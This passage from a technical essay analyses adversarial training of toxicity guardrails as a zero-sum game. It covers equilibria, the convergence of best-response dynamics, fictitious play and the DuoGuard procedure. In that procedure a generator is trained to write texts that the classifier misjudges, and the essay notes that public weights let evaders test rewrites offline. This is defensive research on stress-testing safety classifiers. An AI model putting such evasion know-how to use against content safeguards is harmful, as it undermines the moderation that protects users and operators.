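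The defender can also do better by randomising. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives an example with three points on a line. One class is at 0, the other is split evenly between −1 and 1, and the adversary can move each point by up to 1. One classifier assigns everything below −0.5 to the second class, and another does the same with everything above 0.5. The adversary can make either one wrong every time. If the defender picks one of the two at random, the adversary has to guess which way to move the points at 0, and the error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

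The adversary should randomise too. If it always moved those points to 1, the defender could switch to the first classifier and bring the error rate down to 50%. Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides may randomise, the order of moves doesn't matter and the players can get as close to an equilibrium as they like. They assume the loss has an upper limit, which the floor γ ensures for log loss.

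Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained the first with ordinary adversarial training and the second on attacks against the first. Under a strong attack that took the mixture into account, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single classifier. They caution that the method has no certified guarantee and that researchers in this field have always found better attacks.

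Deng and colleagues' game avoids the no-equilibrium result because the classifier returns a probability and the generator draws its texts at random. But a website that hides every comment above a threshold turns the probabilities into definite verdicts. In the three-text game with β at 1, the equilibrium score for B is 0.41, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 never blocks someone who posts only B. Hiding B 41% of the time would restore the randomness, but a moderator would struggle to justify treating identical comments differently.

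### Neural networks

A network's strategy is a list of weights, and log loss is not convex in the weights. For example, a tiny network might multiply two weights and convert the product into a probability with the logistic function. Weights of 2 and 2 give the correct label a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02, and so do weights of −2 and −2. Averaging the two sets gives weights of 0 and 0, which produce a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Averaging the two networks' probabilities instead would keep the loss at 0.02, but a single network of the same size may not be able to reproduce that average.

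*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with a few exceptions, existing GAN training methods could guarantee at best a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by making a small change to its weights. A player might still gain a great deal from a large change, so a local equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from a real one.

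Their remedy is to let each player use a mixture of networks. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a given architecture has only finitely many possible networks, and von Neumann's original theorem applies to mixtures of them. Mixtures also keep players from getting stuck in local equilibria, because a player can shift towards any better network by using it slightly more often, without passing through all the weights in between.

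Finding a better network is still intractable, so Oliehoek and colleagues settle for a resource-bounded equilibrium, in which neither player finds an improvement after one run of its training procedure. If each run comes within some margin of the best response, the result is an equilibrium to within the same margin. Their algorithm trains a new network for each player against the opponent's current mixture, adds both networks to a growing table of payoffs, and solves the game in that table exactly to get new mixtures. It stops when the new networks do no better than the current mixtures.

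The experiments used artificial data with 9 or 16 clusters of points. The ordinary GAN missed some clusters, while the mixtures covered all of them, in one case with 1,463 parameters compared with the GAN's 7,653. New networks were then trained to exploit the finished players. Even large attackers gained almost nothing against the mixtures, whereas small ones could exploit the ordinary GAN. Points on a plane are very different from text, but the same test would suit a toxicity classifier. It would involve freezing the classifier, training a new generator against it and measuring how far the classifier's loss rises.

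A mixture of toxicity classifiers would take more compute to run than a mixture of generators. Every message would have to pass through several classifiers if the developers averaged their scores, while each training text comes from only one generator.

In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Bose, Gidel and colleagues study a game in which the generator alters images within a set distance and the classifier comes from a chosen class, such as all networks of one design. They prove that the order of moves doesn't matter if the class and the loss are convex and the generator can be any function that respects the distance limit. The set of all functions qualifies as a convex class, as does the set of linear classifiers on fixed features. Networks with a fixed architecture don't qualify, though Bose and colleagues consider them good candidates for approximating the equilibrium.

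Developers can build a guardrail that fits the linear case by freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer to classify toxicity. The log loss is then convex in the trained weights, so if developers also cap the size of those weights and the generator is unrestricted, the equilibrium exists for the real classifier and not just for an idealised one. Training only the last layer makes the classifier weaker, and so probably raises the value of the game. DuoGuard falls outside this case because Deng and colleagues trained all the weights of both models.

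The choice of classifier class also determines what the generator learns to write at equilibrium. Bose and colleagues show that the best generator against a classifier that can be any function makes the label as uncertain as possible given the input. In the toxicity game, such a generator writes ambiguous texts like B, as far as the KL penalty allows. If the class is narrower, the generator can also exploit what those classifiers cannot express. For instance, linear classifiers depend mostly on the average input for each label, so the best attack moves the two averages closer together.

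At equilibrium, the generator's examples are hard for every classifier in the class, including those the generator has never queried. In Bose and colleagues' image experiments, attacks trained this way beat earlier methods by a relative average of 29.9% against undefended networks and 47.2% against robust ones. The networks didn't meet the conditions of their theorem, so these results suggest the game can be useful without a proven equilibrium.

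### The bound without an equilibrium

A similar bound on log loss holds for any classifier, including a neural network, whether or not training has reached an equilibrium. Let w be the highest payoff that any generator can get against the classifier. By the same step as before, the classifier's average log loss against any generator is at most w + β × D(generator ‖ reference generator). The equilibrium classifier has the smallest possible w, which is v.

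The formula for the generator's best response gives w as the average of β ln Z over seeds. In principle, a developer could estimate w for a finished classifier by sampling texts from the reference generator and averaging their weights.

With β at 0.01, this estimate is unreliable because each weight is the probability of the correct label raised to the power −100. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label probability 0.99 on every text in a large sample, so the estimate of w is 0.01. Suppose also that the reference generator writes, once in 10^20 attempts, a text on which that probability is only 0.5. A sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss this text, but its weight is about 10^30, which raises the true w to 0.23. A larger β makes w easier to estimate but weakens the bound for generators far from the reference.

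### Which player moves first

When the conditions of the theorem hold, developers can reveal an equilibrium classifier without weakening its guarantee, because the bound already covers generators designed with full knowledge of it. A classifier trained against one particular generator gives less protection. In the three-text game with β = 1, the classifier that is best against the reference generator allows a payoff of 0.26 once the generator is optimized against it, slightly more than the equilibrium value of 0.25.

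When the conditions fail, the player who moves second may have an advantage, as in matching pennies without mixed strategies. Pinot and colleagues show that the second player always has this advantage in their deterministic game, where an attack designed to work on any classifier does worse than one tailored to a known classifier. A deployed toxicity classifier moves first, and users can then see which of their comments appear, reword the ones that don't and try again.

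This kind of contest is called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) applied it to spam filters in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. They argue that when the two sides' costs are not exact opposites, a filter can rely on its Nash strategy only if the spammer also plays the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter beforehand. Spammers who test messages against the filter violate the last condition. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, the filter needs none of these conditions, because its equilibrium strategy limits its expected loss whatever the spammer does.

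The leader must choose the filter with the lowest loss on the emails that spammers would send in response. This nests one optimisation inside another, and such problems are computationally hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a special case that standard software can handle. If the spammer's loss is smooth and convex and the penalty for altering an email is the squared distance it moves, each email shifts along the direction of the filter's weights by an amount that a single equation determines. The inner optimisation then becomes a set of equations, although the software may stop at a local optimum. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) deals with the problem of local optima for linear predictors with squared error, a setting still far from a language model.

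Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of each of four collections. They tested the filters on later emails, divided into 20 successive periods, and counted the periods in which one filter had a significantly higher F1 score than another. The best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. Against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium with separate objectives for the two players, it won 16 times and lost 14 times. A Stackelberg filter that assumed a zero-sum opponent beat the Nash filter twice and lost to it 57 times.

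The assumptions built into the filters about what spammers want therefore mattered much more than the order of moves. But the people who sent these emails had never seen any of the filters, so the test couldn't measure how hard each filter would be to evade for a spammer who had studied it closely. Measuring that would require new attacks on each finished filter, like the ones Oliehoek and colleagues used.

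*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. The leader's move is the choice of model weights, and the followers' best response is the new data distribution. As the leader in Deng and colleagues' game, a toxicity classifier would minimise w, the payoff after the generator has responded. This target makes sense for neural networks even if their game has no equilibrium, although w is still hard to estimate at small β.

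Brückner and colleagues consider full disclosure a pessimistic assumption for email, because providers don't publish detailed descriptions of their filters. They prefer a repeated simultaneous game when a provider keeps retraining on the attacks it sees. A guardrail whose weights are public is closer to the Stackelberg case, since an evader can download it and test as many rewrites as she likes before sending one.

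## Whether alternating best responses converge

In the second half of their theorem, Deng and colleagues prove that if each player keeps switching to its best response, the pair converges to the equilibrium, provided β is large enough. Their proof requires β to be so large that the generator hardly departs from the reference. At small β, the players can cycle as in matching pennies, even though the game has exactly one equilibrium.

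### The three-text game, round by round

The table shows alternating best responses in the three-text game with β = 1, starting with the classifier that is best against the reference generator. Each row gives the classifier's score for B and the generator's best response to that classifier. The score in the next row is the classifier's best response to that generator.

| Round | Score of B | Toxic seed becomes B | Benign seed becomes B |
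|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Equilibrium | 0.414 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

B's score overshoots the equilibrium every time, because toxic seeds move to B when its score is low and benign seeds move there when it is high. But the overshoot shrinks, and near the equilibrium each error is about 56% as large as the one before.

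A contraction is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction from any starting point converges to the one point that the rule leaves unchanged (Banach's fixed-point theorem). If the rule is "switch to your best response", that point is the Nash equilibrium. Deng and colleagues' proof consists of showing that the two players' best responses, applied one after the other, form a contraction.

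### The contraction proof

Deng and colleagues measure the distance between two strategies by summing the absolute differences in their probabilities. They then bound the Lipschitz constant of each player's best response, which is the largest factor by which that response can magnify a difference in the opponent's strategy.

The generator weights each text by p^(−1/β), where p is the classifier's probability of the correct label. This weight changes fastest when p is small, and p can't fall below the floor γ, so its slope is at most (1/β) × γ^(−1−1/β). Dividing by the sum Z, which is at least δ, turns weights into probabilities. A factor of 2 enters because a change in the classifier alters both the weights and their sum. The generator's constant is therefore

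2 × (number of seeds) / (δ β γ^(1+1/β)).

The classifier's best score for a text is the toxic share of its total probability. If the text is rare, the score is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and a small change in either can move it a long way. The condition that every text has probability at least α limits this. With equally likely seeds, the classifier's constant is 2/(α × number of seeds). When the two constants are multiplied, the number of seeds cancels and leaves

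4 / (δ β α γ^(1+1/β)).

If this is below 1, a best response by one player followed by a best response by the other is a contraction.

In the theory, both players move at the same time, each responding to the other's previous strategy. This produces two separate chains of alternating responses, one starting from the first classifier and the other from the first generator. Both chains converge to the same equilibrium because the contraction has only one fixed point.

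Under the theorem, convergence is linear, which in optimisation means that each pair of responses shrinks the distance to the limit by at least a constant factor. If that factor is one half, ten pairs reduce the distance more than a thousandfold.

### How large β has to be

The condition is hard to meet because α is at most 1/N, where N is the number of possible texts. The floor γ is at most one half, since it applies to both labels. When β is large, δ can't be much above 1. The constant is therefore below 1 only if β is greater than 4N/γ, which is at least 8N.

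β would have to exceed 8N even with a floor of one half, which would force the classifier to score every text at 0.5. With a floor of 0.01, β has to exceed 400N. If N is 10^100, as for 20-token texts, the best response at such a β changes the probability of each text by less than one part in 10^100, so the generator stays practically identical to the reference.

The equilibrium's guarantee is also useless at this β. Its bound on log loss grows in proportion to β, but a floor of 0.01 on predicted probabilities already limits the loss to 4.61. With β above 400N, the bound is below 4.61 only for attackers whose KL divergence from the reference is smaller than about 10^−102.

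The experiments use a β of 0.01 for the generator. Suppose the floor is 0.1, so that the classifier gives no label a probability above 0.9. Each weight is then at least 0.9^(−100), or about 38,000, and δ can be that large. Even with this δ, the constant is about 10^99 times the number of texts, when it should be below 1.

DuoGuard's training could converge without meeting this condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-text game with a floor of 0.01, the condition requires a β above 1,300, but the updates converge with a β of 1.

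The value of the game's β that the experiments correspond to is also uncertain. The 0.01 is the weight in the DPO loss, and it matches the game's β only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with log loss as the score. With DuoGuard's yes-or-no preferences, running DPO to its optimum would move the generator further from the reference than a β of 0.01 implies, while a short training run would leave it closer.

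### A cycle in the three-text game

To see the updates fail, make B rare. Let the reference generator turn toxic and benign seeds into B with probability 0.01 each, and into A or C otherwise, and set β to 0.25. By symmetry, the equilibrium score for B is 0.5. If the classifier starts at 0.4, its scores run

0.40, 0.80, 0.03, 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01, …

and keep alternating between the last two. When B's score is 0.01, the generator turns nearly every toxic seed into B and hardly any benign ones. The classifier learns that B is toxic, and the generator then does the reverse.

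Log odds make the cause visible. The log odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)), so they are zero at 0.5 and positive above it. The generator multiplies a text's probability by s^(−1/β) on toxic seeds and by (1 − s)^(−1/β) on benign ones. The classifier's next score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so

new log odds = −(old log odds)/β + a term from the reference generator + a correction for the sums Z.

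With β at 0.25, the first term multiplies any error by −4. The correction changes this factor to about −3.4 near the equilibrium, so small errors more than triple in size each round.

The same equation gives a much weaker condition for convergence than Deng and colleagues' constant. Take two classifiers whose log odds differ by at most d on every text. The first term then differs by at most d/β, and so does the logarithm of Z for any seed. Because Z enters once for toxic seeds and once for benign ones, the new log odds differ by at most 3d/β. The update is therefore a contraction whenever β is above 3, however many texts there are. (Texts that can come from only one kind of seed have fixed scores and don't affect the argument.)

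Deng and colleagues require a far larger β because one step of their proof replaces each text's reference probability with 1, and another divides by the probability of the rarest text. Their conclusion therefore holds for a reasonable range of β, but a β of 3 is still 300 times the value in the experiments and limits the generator to mild changes. If the classifier gives a text's correct label a probability of 0.01, the text gets a weight of 4.6 at β = 3, compared with 100 at β = 1.

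A small β doesn't always cause a cycle. In the game with rare B, if β is 0.01 and the classifier starts at 0.4, the generator turns nearly every seed into B and the classifier moves to 0.5 in one round. Both players then stay where they are, because the game has only one ambiguous text and the generator has no other to switch to.

The cycle returns when there is a second ambiguous text, D. Suppose the reference generator writes B and D with probability 0.01 each from either kind of seed, and the classifier scores them at 0.49 and 0.51. With β at 0.01, the generator turns 98% of toxic seeds into B, which has the lower score, and 98% of benign seeds into D. The classifier responds by scoring B at 0.98 and D at 0.02. The generator then swaps the two texts, the classifier swaps its scores, and so on. This is matching pennies, with B and D in place of heads and tails. The gap between the log odds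 of B and D is multiplied by −1/β each round, so in this game any β below 1 prevents convergence unless the two scores start equal. In real language, a generator has many ambiguous texts to switch between.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) finds the same pattern in a related setting. A language model repeatedly plays a KL-penalised best response to its own current output, and its reward for an answer is the probability that the answer beats one drawn from that output. The updates converge from any starting point when β is above 0.5, regardless of the number of possible answers.

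If the preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, the updates can cycle. With three such answers, the only equilibrium gives each the same probability. When the winner of each comparison is certain, the updates fail to converge from any other starting point if β is below 0.289, and it is unknown whether they converge if β is between 0.289 and 0.5. Vojnović also proves that when each player has a single choice that is strictly best at the equilibrium, the updates converge from nearby starting points if β is low, and lowering β speeds up convergence. The game with one ambiguous text behaves like this second case, while the game with two ambiguous texts behaves like rock-paper-scissors.

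### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

Cycling can also ruin the resulting classifier. Balcan and colleagues prove this for adversarial training, the standard method of alternating between attacking a model and retraining it on the attacked examples. Their classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. Given the label, the features are independent, and each has a mean of μ for one class and −μ for the other. The adversary can shift every feature of every example by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if ε ≥ |μ|, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse the feature's relation to the label.

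Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and the adversary can shift it by at most ε = 0.02. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The adversary's best attack shifts the feature against that weight, so the positive class averages −0.01. After retraining, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the original feature the other way, which raises the positive class average from 0.01 to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

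Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign in the next round. The weights as a whole therefore do not converge if the classifier relies on enough such features. The proof of non-convergence covers data with one robust feature and many weakly informative ones, and it requires a strong enough penalty on large weights (regularisation).

Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier. It ignores non-robust features because the adversary shifts each one by exactly μ, which makes its average zero in both classes. This shift is smaller than the adversary's limit, ε. Alternating best responses never reach this equilibrium because the adversary always shifts features by the full ε, whatever the classifier's weights.

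On artificial data, Balcan and colleagues compared adversarial training with a method that substitutes the formula for the worst attack into the classifier's loss and minimises the result directly. One robust feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 others had an average of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.01 and an ε of 0.02. Adversarial training produced a classifier that was right on every unaltered test example and on none of the attacked ones. The second method's classifier scored 70% on both, which is the most the robust feature allows.

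A repeat of the comparison on handwritten zeros and ones used an ε of about a quarter of the full brightness range. After ten rounds, the direct method classified about 80% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 20% for adversarial training. The weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round under adversarial training as under the direct method.

With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered adversarial training's robustness by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. The classifier did worse as it came closer to its best response, much as Michel and colleagues' classifier got worse when they brought its adversary closer to a best response.

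For a toxicity classifier, the equivalent of the direct method would be to minimise the payoff after the generator has responded. This avoids the cycle because training accounts for how the generator will respond to the classifier's scores before fixing them, but this payoff is hard to estimate when β is 0.01.

### Fictitious play

Alternating best responses fail to converge in matching pennies. Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, remedies this by having each player respond to the opponent's whole history of moves. In the toxicity game, this means training the classifier on texts from every generator so far, and the generator against the average of every classifier so far.

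This stops the cycle in the game with rare B. With β at 0.25 and a first score of 0.4, the average of the classifier's scores runs

0.40, 0.60, 0.57, 0.53, 0.51, …

and from then on stays within 0.02 of the equilibrium. After n rounds, a new strategy makes up only 1/n of the average, so the players can no longer overreact to each other.

Julia Robinson's proof that fictitious play converges covers games with finitely many actions. Hofbauer and Sorin, in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, extend the result to continuous payoffs that are concave in the maximising player's strategy and convex in the minimising player's. The toxicity game meets these requirements under the conditions in Deng and colleagues' appendix, so fictitious play converges for any positive β, without the restrictions in the contraction proof.

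It can be very slow, however. The usual measure of progress is the total amount the two players could still gain by switching to their best responses. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so that halving it takes at most four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player in which halving the gap takes eight times as many. (An earlier counterexample relied on players choosing between equally good actions in the least helpful way.)

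Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that fictitious play can converge arbitrarily slowly as the number of actions grows. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/k). Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 actions and 256 times as many with 76.

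These games are deliberately difficult and have no KL penalty, so they can't be used to predict how long a toxicity classifier would take. But they show that a proof of convergence may be of little use in predicting the first few rounds, and Deng and colleagues report results for only two rounds of generated data. Convergence is slow partly because the players move in discrete steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Harris that in a continuous-time version of fictitious play, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the elapsed time.

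### Smaller steps in games with a KL penalty

A player can also avoid overshooting by moving only part of the way to its best response. In the game with rare B and β at 0.25, if the classifier moves its log odds a quarter of the way each round while the generator still responds fully, the scores run 0.40, 0.51, 0.50 and no longer cycle.

Recent proofs for games with a KL penalty mostly rely on partial steps of this kind. Many concern preference games, in which two language models compete to write the answer that a judge prefers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses mirror descent, which penalises a model for moving away from either its previous version or the reference. Each step of size η moves the model's log probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way to those of its best response, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If ηβ is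 small enough, the KL divergence of the current model from the equilibrium falls by at least a fraction ηβ each step.

How small the fraction must be depends on β. The proof holds for fractions up to 4β²/(1 + 4β²), which is 0.8 at β = 1 and about 0.0004 at β = 0.01. One step is guaranteed to more than halve the divergence at β = 1, but the guarantee needs about 1,700 steps to halve it at β = 0.01. The rewards in these games lie between 0 and 1, whereas log loss can go well above 1, so the numbers don't carry over exactly to the toxicity game. But the bound gives an idea of the effect of a small β, which is that convergence is still guaranteed, but only with steps far smaller than full best responses.

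Several other results concern the last iterate, which is the strategies at the end of training rather than their average over all rounds. The distinction matters for a toxicity classifier because using the average would mean running every past version on each message, which would take a lot of compute.

*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for self-play with steps that shrink over time. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves it for games with several moves, with an optimisation error that falls roughly as 1/√T after T rounds. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) achieves linear convergence by having each model take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and use that gradient to update from its starting point. Each update therefore takes two iterations. The EGPO analysis also assumes that the model can set the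 probability of each answer separately, which a neural network can't do.

Developers could speed up convergence by raising β, but this changes the equilibrium. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes this trade-off for games where the KL penalty is added only to help solve the original game, which has no penalty. A heavier penalty gives faster convergence, but the amount an opponent could gain against the resulting strategies in the original game grows at most in proportion to the penalty's weight. For a toxicity classifier, a higher β keeps the generator closer to the reference, so the classifier is trained on fewer of the rare texts that adversarial training is supposed to find.

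Practitioners still often choose full best responses because they are simpler. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026), in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study a game that also combines a KL penalty with a logarithmic reward. They describe a method that makes small updates and keeps a running estimate for every prompt. Its average strategies approach the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. But they recommend alternating best responses for large-scale training, since most prompts appear too few times for a running estimate to settle. They also state a convergence bound for the alternating version. The proof uses the standard analysis of no-regret methods, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, but full best responses to the latest opponent don't have this property in general.

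DuoGuard falls between alternating best responses and fictitious play. Its classifier trains on data kept from all earlier rounds, while its generator faces only the newest classifier. In the game with two ambiguous texts and a β of 0.01, training the classifier on all the texts so far is enough to make its scores settle towards 0.5. If it starts by scoring B at 0.49, its next scores for B are 0.98, 0.49, 0.65, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.49. The generator doesn't settle in those rounds and alternates between sending toxic seeds to B and sending them to D.

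## How the game is run as a training procedure

DuoGuard runs the game in rounds, updating each player once per round. The generator writes new texts, the current classifier scores them, and both models then train on the results. A round takes about three days, and Deng and colleagues show results for two rounds.

### One round of DuoGuard

*DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025, first version) describes a seed set of about 2.06 million texts from public datasets. The set is 81.4% English, 8.9% French, 5.2% Spanish and 4.5% German. The harmful seeds include hate speech, abusive comments and prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Many of the benign seeds are everyday requests to chatbots. To discourage the classifier from relying on single words, the researchers added harmless medical and legal questions and removed some harmful texts dominated by particular words.

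The classifier starts as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a multilingual language model with half a billion parameters. Deng and colleagues replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a probability for each of twelve kinds of harm. They then train the whole model on the seeds to produce the round 0 classifier.

Round 1 begins with the generator, the eight-billion-parameter Dolphin model, which receives a seed, the seed's label and a target language and writes eight new texts. It is told to keep the same subject and a similar tone and length, which is a looser requirement than translation. The researchers discard refusals, texts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters, and texts whose harm rating doesn't fit the seed's label.

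The round-0 classifier scores the remaining texts. Those it misclassifies join the training set, and Deng and colleagues retrain the classifier from scratch (presumably from the original Qwen2.5 weights) on the seeds plus every misclassified text so far. They use the correctly classified texts to train the generator, as the dispreferred halves of DPO pairs whose preferred halves are misclassified texts from the same seed. The correctly classified texts never enter the classifier's training set.

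Deng and colleagues report 48 hours for generating the texts, 10 for training the classifier and 16 for updating the generator. That makes 74 hours per round, about two thirds of it spent generating texts. Eight texts from each of 2.06 million seeds would be 16.5 million texts for one target language, most of which the procedure discards. The dataset for round 1 has 1.12 million rows, according to the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Hugging Face's *DuoGuard*), which also lists a slightly larger seed set of 2.2 million.

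The new texts have a different mix of languages from the seeds. English falls to 13%, while German rises to 35%, French to 27% and Spanish to 24%. Keeping only the texts the classifier gets wrong contributes to this shift, because a classifier trained mostly on English makes more mistakes in the other languages.

The generator trains on texts that the old classifier scored, so a newer classifier already exists by the time the generator's update is finished. In this respect the procedure closely follows the theorem, in which both players also respond to each other's previous strategy.

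### What the classifier trains on

In theory, the classifier trains only on what the latest generator writes. DuoGuard's classifier also trains on the seeds and the errors from all earlier rounds, which should make it more stable. Old attacks stay in the training set, so the classifier is less likely to start missing them again, and the accumulated data reduces cycling, as fictitious play does. The seeds also keep plainly toxic texts in the training set, even if the generator stops writing them.

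The drawback of keeping texts from earlier rounds is that the classifier responds more slowly to a new generator. If every round added 1.12 million texts, the newest texts would fall from 35% of the training set after one round to 8% after ten.

The procedure also draws its seeds from the growing training set, so from round 2 on, the generator rewrites some of its own earlier texts. The theory assumes a fixed distribution of seeds. When the distribution changes, so does the payoff, and each round becomes a slightly different game with a different equilibrium. Label errors can also build up. If 95% of rewrites keep their seed's label, about 90% of texts rewritten twice keep the original label.

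Adding only the misclassified texts is a larger departure, because it changes the share of toxic labels among the training copies of an ambiguous text. For example, 100 seeds in the three-text game, in the proportions the reference generator would write, include 40 copies of A, 30 of B and 30 of C. Of the 30 copies of B, 10 are labeled toxic and 20 benign. A classifier that fits these shares exactly gives B a score of 1/3, so at a threshold of 0.5 it classifies B as benign.

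Now let the reference generator write eight texts from each seed. It produces 80 toxic copies of B and 160 benign ones. The benign copies are correctly classified and drop out, while all 80 toxic copies go into the training set. B now has 90 toxic labels and 20 benign ones, and its score jumps to 0.82, although the generator has not changed and the correct posterior is still 1/3. In the next round the errors are the 160 benign copies. If the generator stays the same and keeps using the original 100 seeds, the scores run

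0.33, 0.82, 0.33, 0.49, 0.58, 0.42, 0.49, …

and close in on 0.5. Each round adds copies with whichever label the classifier got wrong, so the score always moves towards the threshold. An ambiguous text with a posterior of 0.2 would end up in the same place as one with a posterior of 0.8.

This may be an acceptable tradeoff for a classifier that only has to decide whether a text is toxic. The added texts are the kind it handles worst, and a small model learns little from millions of examples it already gets right. But its scores are no longer the probabilities that the classifier's best response would give, so a site that wants to hide only comments with at least a 90% chance of being toxic can't use the score as that probability.

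The same selection can change the balance of toxic and benign examples within a language, which the theory treats as fixed. Suppose the round-0 classifier misses 40% of toxic German texts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. If the generator writes equal numbers of both and only the misclassified texts are kept, the new German data contains eight toxic texts for every benign one, and the retrained classifier may learn that German itself is a sign of toxicity.

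### What the generator learns from

The theory compares two texts by the difference in their log losses. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on one text and 0.4 on another, the first text should win 80% of comparisons. DuoGuard never pairs these two texts, because the classifier has misclassified both. If the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, the first text should win 51% of the time under the theory, but it always wins in DuoGuard.

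DuoGuard's generator therefore learns to get texts across the threshold but isn't directly trained to make the classifier confidently wrong. This is probably an advantage, because mislabeled texts tend to produce the most confident errors, as Michel and colleagues found with exact reweighting. A yes-or-no preference gives these texts no more weight than narrow mistakes.

The disadvantage is that β then controls the generator only weakly, as happens whenever one text in a pair always wins. The length of training limits the generator more than the penalty does. Deng and colleagues train the generator for a single pass over the pairs, at one hundredth of the classifier's learning rate. How far the generator moves depends on these settings, which the best-response formula doesn't include.

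The generator's settings also include an "RPO alpha" of 0.4. In widely used DPO software, a setting of that name adds ordinary language-model training on the preferred text of each pair, which counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both texts. The added training also moves the optimum away from the best response, because the objective now favors imitating past successes as well as widening the gap between preferred and rejected texts.

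A seed contributes a pair only if at least one of its eight texts fools the classifier. If each text has a 10% chance of doing so, about 57% of seeds will have at least one that does. If the chance is 1%, about 8% will. The generator therefore trains mostly on seeds where the classifier is weak, and hardly at all on those where errors are rare.

Deng and colleagues generate texts at a temperature of 0.7, which they chose to encourage diversity and creativity. This gives more variety than always picking the most likely token, but less than sampling from the generator's own distribution. Temperature changes the probabilities of the next token before the model draws one. At 1 the probabilities stay the same, as the theory assumes, and below 1 the likely tokens become more likely. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the second to about 0.04. A token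 with a probability of 0.01 falls to about 0.0014. An unusual text needs several unlikely tokens in a row, so this setting makes rare texts even rarer, though the texts are probably more fluent.

The filters have a similar effect. The classifier receives only the generator outputs that the researchers keep, and the distribution of those outputs appears nowhere in the payoff. For example, a long, rambling rewrite of a short insult never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have mislabeled it.

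### Twelve categories in place of one label

The game in the theory has one label, toxic or benign, but DuoGuard's seeds have twelve, one for each category of harm, such as hate, violent crimes, privacy, or suicide and self-harm. A harmful text may belong to several categories, and a benign one belongs to none. Deng and colleagues derived the categories from the original datasets' labels and checked them manually. Where those labels weren't enough, they prompted the language model Llama 3.1 three times and used the consistency of its answers to decide the category.

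The classifier's training loss is the sum of twelve log losses. The theory would still hold if the generator's reward were the same sum, because the payoff would still be convex in the classifier's probabilities. The classifier's best response would then be a separate posterior for each category.

The verdict, however, depends on the highest of the twelve probabilities. According to the model's card, Hugging Face's *DuoGuard-0.5B*, a text counts as unsafe if that probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Deng and colleagues sort texts by whether the verdict matches the seed's label, so the generator learns from the highest probability while the classifier learns from all twelve.

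A text that the classifier gets right can have a higher training loss than one it gets wrong. Suppose a benign text gets a probability of 0.1 in each of the twelve categories. The verdict is correct, but the loss is 12 × 0.105 = 1.26. Another benign text, which gets 0.55 for hate and almost zero for everything else, is misclassified with a loss of only 0.80. This couldn't happen with a single label. Using twelve categories therefore brings back a form of Robey and colleagues' objection that an attacker who raises the loss may not be causing errors. DuoGuard's generator avoids that problem by learning from errors directly, but then the two players no longer share a payoff, and the minimax theorem doesn't cover their game.

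The highest probability also understates the chance that a text is harmful. If a text has a 40% chance of being hate and an independent 40% chance of inciting violence, the chance that it is at least one of the two is 64%, but its highest score is 0.4, so the classifier labels it "safe". The chance that a text is harmful in some way is never lower than the chance for its most likely category, so the rule tends to let borderline texts through. The model card leaves the threshold to developers, who can lower it to compensate.

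A rewrite keeps all twelve of its seed's labels. If the generator turns a threat into a racist remark, the overall label of harmful is still correct, but the category labels are wrong, and the classifier trains on a hateful text marked as not hateful. The theory does not account for this error.

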